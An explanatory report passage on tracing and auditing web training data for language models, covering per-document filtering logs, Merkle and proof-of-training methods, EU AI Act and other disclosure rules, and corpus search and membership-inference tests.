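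RedPajama-V2, another open corpus, publishes measurements of its documents on a similar scale. It consists of mostly unfiltered text from 84 Common Crawl snapshots, with 46 quality measures for each document in a large subset (Weber, Fu and colleagues, *RedPajama*, 2024). *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that the corpus has more than 100 billion documents and that 30 billion of them have these measures. Storing 46 scores instead of ten would increase the 88-byte record to 232 bytes and the log for 97 billion documents to 22.5 terabytes.

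Both corpora let users set their own thresholds, and anyone can look up how a given page scored. But neither records what a particular developer then did. If a company trains on a tenth of RedPajama-V2, the published data doesn't show what it chose.

Some tools for smaller datasets do record decisions. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, open-source software for preparing the examples used after pretraining. Each step adds an entry to the sample's history with the step's name and version, the time and a hash of the settings. A step that rejects a sample must attach a reason, such as the name of the failed check and the score. The developers treat any unrecorded removal as a bug, and every run ends by writing all the rejected samples to a file. These records are close to what the residents' group would need, though a web corpus is many times larger than the datasets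 the tool was built for.

### Proving that a record is in the log

Suppose the group asks about its article and the developer sends back 88 bytes. The developer could have made them up after receiving the request. Publishing the whole log in advance would rule this out, but the developer may not want to do that because of secrecy or privacy. A Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one, lets the developer commit to the log without publishing it.

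For a log of eight records, the developer first hashes each record. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this step leaves two hashes, then one, called the root. The developer publishes the root, which is only 32 bytes long but would change if any record changed.

Suppose the group's article is record 3. The developer sends the record with three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The group hashes record 3, joins the result to the hash of record 4, and hashes the pair. It then combines this new hash in the same way with the other two, one at a time. If the final hash matches the published root, the record was in the log when the developer published the root.

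Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Starting from one record, 36 doublings give about 69 billion records and 37 give about 137 billion, so a log of 97 billion needs 37 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 1,184 bytes, and a phone could check the proof in an instant.

The developer can also prove that the log has no record of a page if it sorts the records by URL identifier before building the tree. It does this by showing two neighbouring records whose identifiers fall on either side of the page's. An auditor with access to the whole log would have to check the sorting once. Such a proof would help the group if the crawler had never fetched its article.

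These proofs do not show that the log is complete. A developer could leave out a million embarrassing pages before building the tree, and every proof about the other records would still work. The proofs also do not show that the entries are true, since a made-up score can be hashed just like a real one. The developer could also give different roots to different people, unless it has to publish the root. Above all, a Merkle tree does not show what a model was trained on, since the developer could log one corpus and train on another.

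### Was the model trained on the logged corpus?

One approach links the two records. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that starts with the Merkle root of the training documents' identifiers and a fingerprint of the untrained model, adds hash-chained entries during training, and ends with a fingerprint of the finished model. An auditor can check that the root, the chain and both models match. This makes tampering detectable, but the ledger still relies on the developer to have written true entries.

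*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the harder problem, Proof-of-Training-Data. A trainer must convince a verifier that a particular model came from a particular dataset, even though the trainer may be lying and has plenty of time to prepare. It is hard to check this by repeating the training, because a regulator that did so for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined, and small differences between chips mean that two honest runs never give exactly the same model.

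They propose cheaper tests, for which the trainer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The main one relies on a habit of language models, which for a while predict text they have just seen unusually well. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text the model has not seen − loss on *d*,

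where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In an honest run, *M* is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. If the trainer claims to have used text that it skipped, there is no such peak.

The team tested this on a small GPT-2 model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. By checking 1% of the text, they could identify stretches of training where the trainer had secretly skipped some of the data, even when it had skipped only 5%. They also require the trainer to derive the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset gives a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards that fits the checkpoints. Together, the new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run.

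Hidden additions are much harder to catch than omissions, because a verifier cannot test for text it does not know about. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the model's parameters had changed more than usual over that stretch, and repeating that part of the training exposed the difference. A modest addition in a few places would escape detection, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The pool article's 800 tokens would have made up 0.16% of the text their model processed in a single step.

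*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a developer did not use a given text as an unsolved problem. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, offer a partial solution with software that runs alongside the training program. At every model update, it writes a signed entry with a fingerprint of the parameters before and after, and a hash of the text used. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they give the recorded result. Anyone can then ask whether a particular text was in the recorded data.

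Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system caught nearly all hidden additions, removals and substitutions that were large enough to influence a model in earlier studies of data poisoning. A change to a single page is harder to catch. If the random repeats were the only safeguard, a trainer who tampered with a single update would escape detection 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for one who tampered with 500 updates.

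Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the entries, even though it runs on the trainer's own computers. They disguise its code to make this difficult. A determined company with full control of its machines might still manage it, so the guarantee is weaker than the mathematics suggests.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that assumption. Such a proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data used in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides existing systems for AI into those that prove a model's output, those that prove each step of training and those that prove some property of the training. Proving each step would be most useful here, but it is extremely slow. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest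 image-recognition network, and consider the approach impractical for large language models.

With their own system, the developer instead proves how well a finished model predicts texts chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. Proving the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor learns how the model behaves, but not which data it was trained on.

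Proofs of a model's output might have a more modest use. A developer could prove that the classifier it had committed to gave the pool article the recorded score, without revealing the classifier. If each proof took 41 seconds, this would be practical for a disputed page but not for the whole log, since 97 billion proofs would take one machine about 126,000 years. These proofs would also help with pages that never reached the model, which proofs of training do not cover. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*", and someone whose page was dropped would need those claims to cover filtering.

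### Scores, reasons and reruns

Even if all this works and the group has proof that its article scored 2.7 when the threshold was 3, it still has no explanation for the score. The classifier learned to imitate another model's labels, and nobody wrote down what separates a 2.7 from a 3. *Essential-Web v1.0* calls the quality classifiers behind other large corpora "uninterpretable" and presents its 12 labels as an alternative. A developer that filters on those labels can at least give the group a reason it can dispute, such as that the page was an advertisement or had text missing. But a small model assigns those labels too, so the group still has no explanation of why its article was labeled an advertisement.

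The developer could get closer to a reason by experimenting, for example by removing the bullet points and running the classifier again to see whether the score passes 3. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran this kind of experiment with their Wikipedia-style rewrites. A full explanation also needs the reason the threshold was 3, which an audit trail supplies.

Any such rerun needs the exact classifier, along with the same text extractor and settings. Weber and colleagues had to guess at some of this when they tried to rebuild the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model from its published description, which did not specify the five Common Crawl snapshots Meta had used or give any details of the classifier. The team picked five snapshots, trained their own classifier on pages that Wikipedia cites, and chose a threshold of 0.25 because it produced about as much text as Meta's. The resulting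 corpus was about the right size, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many of its pages were also in the original. A model they trained on it scored 4.1 points below LLaMA on a standard set of tests, which they put down partly to differences in the data and partly to the older chips they had to use.

Developers therefore cannot use a rebuilt classifier to determine what the original did to a particular page. Keeping the original takes little storage, since a model with 500 million parameters is about one gigabyte. The two-byte version number in the log is useful only if the developer has archived the software it refers to.

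### Keeping records and deleting data

A rerun also requires the text, but the log contains only its hash. Storing the 111 trillion tokens that reached Reflection's fuzzy deduplication stage in the four subjects tabulated earlier would take about 330 terabytes, at FineWeb's ratio of bytes to tokens. That is almost 40 times the size of the log, though a large company could afford it. A developer could instead store a pointer to each page in Common Crawl's archive, but the pointer is useless if the page is later removed from the archive.

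The more serious objection is that the developer may have dropped the text because it should not have it. Filters remove private information, passwords and illegal material, some of which is a crime to possess. One of CuratorKIT's checks, for example, rejects samples that contain passwords or access keys, and the software then writes rejected samples to a file with the reasons. As the paper describes it, that file would collect the secrets that the check had removed.

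Personal data raises the same conflict. Suppose a woman asks a developer to delete a page about her illness. If the developer erases every trace, its next crawl could collect the page again, and the developer cannot show her that it complied. If it keeps the hash and the URL identifier, it can recognise the page and block it. But a hash is not anonymous, because anyone who has the address can compute the identifier and look it up. The entry might then reveal that someone asked for the page to be deleted.

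Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators whether they saved the raw data and how they will enforce any limit on keeping it. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs hold as little personal content as possible and favour descriptions over raw text. Neither paper works out what to do about dropped documents, but a developer could sensibly decide based on why each one was dropped. It could keep the text of pages that failed on length, format or quality until the time for appeals ends, then delete it. If a page failed because of private or illegal content, the developer could delete the text at once and keep only the record.

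An append-only log can also allow deletion. If the developer erases one of the 88-byte records but keeps its hash in the Merkle tree, the root stays the same and the proofs for all the other records still work. Anyone who later wants to challenge the decision in the erased record can see that the log once had a record in that position, but neither they nor the developer can recover its contents.

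## What does the EU AI Act require developers to record and publish?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has two sets of rules on training data. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, which include programs that screen job applicants and software in some medical devices. Article 53 covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and mostly requires their developers to document what they did. Article 10's stricter rules therefore do not apply directly to the kind of corpus that might have included the pool article.

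The Act dates from 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the old and new wording side by side.

### Article 10 and high-risk systems

If a company trains a program to rank job applications, the Act calls that company the provider. Article 10 requires the provider to manage its training, validation and testing data in ways that suit the program's purpose, and paragraph 2 lists eight things the provider must cover. The table pairs each with its nearest equivalent in a web pipeline, to show what the article would require if it applied to a language model's corpus.

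| Point | What the provider must cover | Nearest equivalent for a web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Relevant design choices | Keeping nine quality tiers instead of three |
| (b) | How it collected the data, where the data came from, and the original purpose of any personal data | Choosing crawls and recording page addresses |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation | Text extraction, filtering and deduplication |
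| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | Assuming that a classifier's score measures usefulness |
| (e) | Whether enough suitable data exist | Checking how much text is left for the training run |
| (f) | Possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination | Comparing removal rates between groups |
| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | Replacing a blocklist that removes harmless pages |
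| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to fill them | Finding kinds of speech that the crawler never collects |

A provider that wrote all this down would have something close to a datasheet. Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, uses the word "datasheets". Points (f) and (g) also require the provider to look for harmful bias and address it. By contrast, the people who audited web filters were mostly outsiders, and no developer had to act on what they found.

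Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, with as few errors and gaps as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Several datasets can meet these requirements together even if none does so alone. Paragraph 4 also requires the data to reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the purpose requires.

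For the job-ranking program, these words have a fairly clear meaning. If a third of applicants are over 50 but only one in twenty people in the training data is, anyone with the figures can see the problem, and the company can collect more examples of older applicants.

Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work in use. For example, a system that identifies people remotely from their faces must log when each use started and ended. Article 12 does not require providers to log every text they discarded while preparing their data.

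These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide that shares the amending law's title, puts the delay at 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for the products.

Article 10 could still affect language models indirectly. If the company builds its job-ranking program on someone else's language model, the program is high-risk and the company is responsible for the program's data. It can examine the few thousand applications it used for fine-tuning, but it has no practical way to examine trillions of tokens of pretraining text, and Article 10 does not by itself require the model's developer to examine them. The company can expect at most a description of the model, which Article 53 requires the developer to supply.

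### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To find out whether a filter treats gay authors differently, someone has to know which authors are gay. EU data-protection law tightly limits the use of data on sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion, health and political opinions. An exception in Article 10(5) of the AI Act used to let providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved that rule to a new Article 4a.

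The new article also extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The European Parliament and Council justify this by saying that harmful bias can come from how an organisation uses a system, or from systems that are not high-risk. A language model developer could therefore, in principle, test its quality classifier on pages by authors whose ethnicity or sexual orientation it knew.

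The developer may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the bias test. It must protect the sensitive data, limit access to them and record why it needed them. It may not pass them to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. These safeguards are sensible for the authors, but they make independent checking harder because outside auditors cannot have the data and nobody can repeat the test after the deletion.

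The exception is also limited to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. It permits tests for these biases but does not require them, and under Article 4a developers of other models have no duty to carry them out.

### Representative of what?

Article 10's data requirements depend on a system's intended purpose, but a language model can have many purposes. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. One person may use it to do chemistry homework and another to write a letter to the council. Even if the EU extended Article 10 to these models, developers would still have to decide what their training data should represent.

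A filtered training corpus, whether good or bad, is not meant to represent the web. A representative corpus would be something like a random sample of pages, including all the spam and boilerplate. Common Crawl's archive is not such a sample, since its quotas favour well-linked domains, and developers filter the archive because they do not want a representative sample.

A developer could also aim to represent people, giving regions with equal populations equal amounts of text. If two regions had equal populations but the first had a hundred times as much text online, the developer could balance them by discarding 99% of the first region's text, training on the second region's text a hundred times, or combining the two methods, for example by discarding 90% of the first region's text and using the second region's text ten times. These are large adjustments, well outside the range of average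 weights in Beam's training run. *FineWeb-CLaR* found hundredfold gaps between regions, though its regions also differ in population.

The reading closest to Article 10 is that the corpus should suit the people who will use the model or be affected by its use. But a developer knows little about these people before training, and who uses the model later depends partly on how well it works for them. If a model handles Welsh badly, few people will use it in Welsh, and Welsh will then seem unimportant to anyone judging by usage figures.

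The choice would affect the pool article. A corpus meant to mirror the web needs very few pages from residents' groups, because they write so little of it, but one meant to represent people might need many more, since most people live in places that nobody writes much about. Article 10 provides no criterion for choosing between these aims.

The requirement that data be free of errors is just as hard to apply. In the job-ranking program, an error might be an application with the wrong label. A web corpus contains novels, outdated timetables and disputes that include false claims, and a model may need all of them to work well.

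A more workable approach would be for the developer to name some purposes itself and measure the corpus against them. For example, it could promise to serve speakers of all 24 official EU languages and publish the amount of text and the removal rate for each language. Outsiders could then at least test the claim that the corpus is "sufficiently representative".

Technical standards should eventually make the Act's wording more precise for high-risk systems. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including one on the governance and quality of datasets. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. But the standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council cite the delay as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Until a standard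 on datasets is in place, each provider has to work out for itself how representative its data needs to be.

### The confidential file

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of language models to keep technical documentation of each model. Under Annex XI, this must include the type and provenance of the training data, how they obtained and selected it, and how they curated it, such as by cleaning and filtering. They must also describe how they detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases, and give the reasons for their key design choices.

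This part of the Act comes closest to the decisions that could have removed the pool article. A careful developer might use the file to explain its blocklist, its rules on bullet points and the threshold of its quality classifier. The file is about as detailed as the pretraining part of Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail, which records policies and dataset versions but not individual documents.

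The developer gives its technical documentation, on request, to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These bodies must keep it confidential, and the public cannot read it. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate description of where the training data came from and how it was curated, subject to trade secret protection.

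Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, do not have to prepare either document unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 53 still requires them to adopt a copyright policy that respects opt-outs and to publish a summary of the training content.

### The public summary

The summary is the only document on training data that Article 53 requires every developer to publish. Its form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which followed a consultation with more than 430 responses.

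The template requires the most detail about data sources. A developer must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used of that type. If it ran its own crawlers, it must name them, describe their behaviour and give the dates of collection. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

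This list could run to a few million domains for a developer crawling on the scale of Common Crawl, whose August 2026 crawl reached 40.2 million hosts (one domain can contain several). MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that developers were unsure how far the requirement reached. The most natural reading is that they must list the 10% of domains that supplied the most text. A company might prefer to list only the few giant sites that together supply 10% of the text.

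The residents' group probably would not find its site on either version of the list, because the site would need to have more text than nine out of ten others. If the developer got the page from Common Crawl, it would not have to list the domain at all. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset and requires domains only from the developer's own crawling. A developer can therefore use the largest public source of web text and comply by naming the dataset.

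The template requires much less detail about what happens after collection. Developers must describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. The instructions expressly exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". This exclusion covers quality classifiers, which in Reflection's pipeline removed half the tokens that reached them. The closest requirement is that developers who used only part of a large public dataset must indicate their general approach to selecting that part.

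The template also omits mixture weights, the share of training data drawn from each source. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. A corpus of 11 trillion tokens therefore falls in the same band as one of 100 trillion.

The Commission's reason for these limits is commercial secrecy. It says it weighed the public's interests against the need to protect confidential information, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The Act's preamble also calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a stricter template, objects in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the Commission accepts broad ranges where it should have asked for exact figures on size, composition and provenance.

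The secrecy argument has some force, since a good filter is expensive to develop and a rival could copy it, but it does not justify leaving out filtering altogether. Reflection and Meituan have published their filtering stages, several of their thresholds and how much text they removed, apparently without expecting serious harm to their businesses. A template could include the same information and still let companies keep their classifiers private.

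### How the summaries turned out

For months, the leading developers published nothing that followed the template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries in a January 2026 search, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still reported none from the leading developers.

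Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents with 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its contact details. A document earns 1 point, half a point or none on each check, weighted by the check's importance. Each check counts towards either a transparency score (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) or a usefulness score (how easily people can obtain and understand the information). One researcher scored each document and another verified the result.

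The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models ranked highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Phi-4 ranked last, with a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about Phi-4's training data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

The researchers counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who filled them in, so a low grade does not prove a breach of the law. A high grade does not always mean much disclosure, either. The image company Bria got an A for usefulness partly because it trains only on licensed data, about which the template calls for very little information. According to the paper, a document's overall score is the average of its section scores, but the published figures do not match. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has a usefulness score of 86%, while its sections average about 70%. The Polish model Bielik has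 a score of 71%, while its sections average about 83%. Small differences between grades therefore mean little, though the gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is far too wide to be explained by these discrepancies.

Many more summaries appeared once the AI Office could enforce the rule. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. The lab had graded 64 of them, with these results.

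| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The best grades went mostly to small or publicly supported projects, such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral scored above C+ on either measure. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

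The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none that the group could find. The group calls this analysis preliminary, and the true number may be lower because the Commission lets a developer use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical. Google, which developed 14 of the 46 models, tends to publish one document for a whole family. But any summary that the group's specialists missed would be of little use to a novelist, who probably couldn't find it either.

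The most important omission the August review found was that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled, although the template asks for the scraped domains. Most said they had used Common Crawl but not which of its crawls. Each crawl is a separate public archive, so anyone who knew its date could look up whether a page was in it. Some developers used noncommittal wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content.

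The developers have explained little in public. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not reply, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The researchers also wrote to the four developers that had published formal summaries, but only the Swiss AI Initiative had answered by the time of the paper. It accepted the criticisms and promised to address them in its next summary.

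Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. That week, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with copyright rules. It had also contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored its informal questions. A company that fails to answer a formal request can receive another, and then a fine.

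The threat of fines may have led companies to publish the form, but so far few have filled it in well. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) see a wider pattern in data transparency policies, which they compare to nutrition labels for food. They argue that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes a disclosure effective.

### California and China

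California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data in twelve categories, including copyrighted material, personal information and synthetic data. It requires slightly more information about filtering than the EU's template does, because developers must state whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose.

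*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that the answers have been just as vague in practice. OpenAI's disclosure mentions public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

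Orr doubts that more detailed lists would solve the problem. Developers build datasets by trial and error and write the documentation afterwards, as if each step had followed naturally from the last. Readers learn what the dataset contains, but not why developers chose those contents or that they had other options. Reflection's account of its nine quality tiers is a useful exception because it gives the alternatives and explains the choice.

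China has developers check their training data rather than describe it. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version calls for people to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96% must be free of listed risks. These risks include political content that the state forbids, discrimination, and infringement of rights. Where software does the checking, it must cover at least 10% of the data, and 98% must pass.

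A random sample of 4,000 documents is enough to estimate the share of unacceptable documents to within about 0.6 percentage points, however large the corpus is. It is no help in tracing a particular page, because the chance that the sample includes a given document from a corpus of 97 billion is about one in 24 million. The inspectors also see only what the developer kept, so they could approve a corpus without noticing that a filter had removed the pages of every residents' group in the country.

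### What an excluded author can learn

The EU's public summary is meant to help people exercise rights they already have. A novelist whose book is in a corpus may have a claim under copyright law, and the summary might provide some evidence for it. The summary can't help the residents' group in this way, because the group has no right to be included in the corpus.

The European Commission's one suggestion for tracing has the same limit. It recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a particular domain. This is voluntary, and developers who answer "no" need not give a reason. The Commission also says that the AI Office will not check whether a developer used specific content.

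The confidential file might contain the rule that removed the pool article. Officials could read it and question the developer, but they could not pass it on to the group. The Commission can revise the template and amend Annex XI without a new law. A new section on filtering rules and removal rates would let outsiders challenge a rule that discards pages like the group's, but it would not show which rule had removed the article. Articles 10, 4a and 53 do not entitle the author of an excluded page to know the reason, or oblige the developer to reconsider.

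## How can an outsider find out whether a text was used?

If the developer has released its corpus, an outsider can search it. If not, the outsider has to infer the answer from how the model behaves, or persuade a court to make the developer hand over its files.

### Searching an open corpus

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that can search trillions of tokens without reading through them all for every query, which would be far too slow. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there.

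Their toy corpus is the string "aabaca". The strings that run from each of its six positions to the end are, in alphabetical order, *a*, *aabaca*, *abaca*, *aca*, *baca* and *ca*. The suffix array stores only their starting positions: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Sorting puts all the places where a phrase occurs next to one another, so "a" occupies the first four entries and "ab" only the third. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the process on that half. Each step halves the list, so searching 5 trillion tokens takes only about 43 steps.

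The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the sorted list. The index for the first RedPajama corpus, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, is about 10 terabytes, and one large machine built it in two days. Counting how often a phrase appears takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The team indexed four open corpora, including C4, and put a search page online.

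The residents' group could search for a distinctive sentence from its pool article. The search would find it even if deduplication had kept only the newspaper's reprint. The group should try several sentences, because the match must be exact and the text extractor may have changed a dash or dropped a line.

OLMoTrace works in the other direction, from a model's answer back to its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it on infini-gram for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion training tokens. It keeps those made up of the rarest words, about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Finally, it merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.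 For an average answer of 458 tokens, the search takes about 4.5 seconds.

Exact matching fails when someone has changed the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. A paraphrase of the pool article would probably cause the same problem.

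### Testing membership without seeing the corpus

A user could copy whole documents out of a search index by searching for a phrase and then for longer and longer versions of it. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, propose that developers instead publish a compact file that people can use to test whether a text is in the corpus, without being able to read the corpus. Their version is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each string in the corpus, hash functions pick a few positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To test a string, a user checks the positions that the same functions pick for it. If any of those bits is still 0, the string is not in the filter.

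Suppose the row has 16 bits and each string gets two positions. The developer stores the first three strings below, and a user tests the other two.

| String | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| swimming pool | 3, 11 | Stored |
| council plan | 6, 14 | Stored |
| public meeting | 3, 9 | Stored |
| town library | 6, 12 | Bit 12 is 0, so the string is absent |
| bus timetable | 9, 14 | Both bits are 1, so it matches by accident |

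Five of the 16 bits are now 1, so a string that the developer never stored has a (5/16)² chance of matching, or about 10%. A longer row makes such false positives rarer. Marone and Van Durme used about 14 bits per string for the Pile, an open corpus, and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.1%. They measured 0.07% on newspaper articles published after the Pile. The file takes 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the corpus's size. A rate of 1% would need 18 gigabytes, and 0.01% would need 36.

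The filter stores the corpus as consecutive 50-character strings. A user does not know where the strings begin, so the program tests every 50-character window of the query. The pool article has roughly 3,600 characters and therefore about 3,550 windows, of which three or four would match by accident even if the article were not in the corpus. If the article is in the corpus, about 70 matches appear in a row, one every 50 characters. The chance of even three accidental matches in a row, each 50 characters apart, anywhere in the article is about 3 in a million.

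Marone and Van Durme point out that a closed developer could also publish such a file, because it contains only traces of hashes. At 3% of the corpus's size, a portrait of FineWeb would take about 1.3 terabytes. The developers of StarCoder, a model for writing code, released a portrait of their training data, and *StarCoder* (2023) also describes a full search index. But a portrait, like a Merkle tree, does not prove that the developer included everything.

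### Guessing from the model's behaviour

An outsider who has neither the corpus nor a portrait of it can try membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Like Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, this relies on models being better at predicting text they were trained on. But some text is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it, so a good prediction proves little without a comparison.

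In the Likelihood Ratio Attack, one of the strongest methods, the tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of documents, so about half the models have trained on any given document. The tester records how well the models that trained on the document predict it and how well the others do, then checks which group the target model resembles.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried this at a larger scale than anyone had before in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on text from C4. They then ran the attack on pairs of documents, only one of which the target model had trained on, and measured how often it identified the right one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With realistic training, the best result was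 70%, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the result for the largest model was 55%.

Even the attack's most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents it rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. For many other documents, the guess was close to random and could change if the researchers retrained the model with the documents in a different order.

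These tests also favoured the attacker, who knew the model's design, had the pool its training data came from, and could train 128 reference models for each attack. No outsider could train 128 copies of a leading commercial model. Attacks without reference models have often done no better than chance. Some earlier studies reported success rates near 80%, but their examples of unused text were documents written after the model's training, so an attack could do well just by recognising newer writing.

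Single documents are hard to detect because most of them, like the pool article, barely change the model, and much of what it could learn from them is also in other pages. Repetition helps the attacker. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the attack's success rate rose from 62% to 74%. Longer documents and those seen late in training were also easier to detect. A page that a developer repeats ten times because it has many duplicates is therefore easier to detect than the pool article.

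Most of the higher figures from 2026 come from fine-tuning, where the model trains on far less text. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports 74% for a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 77% for one with 70 billion. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs much less compute, running the text once through the target and once through a reference model. The test models had trained on each text three times.

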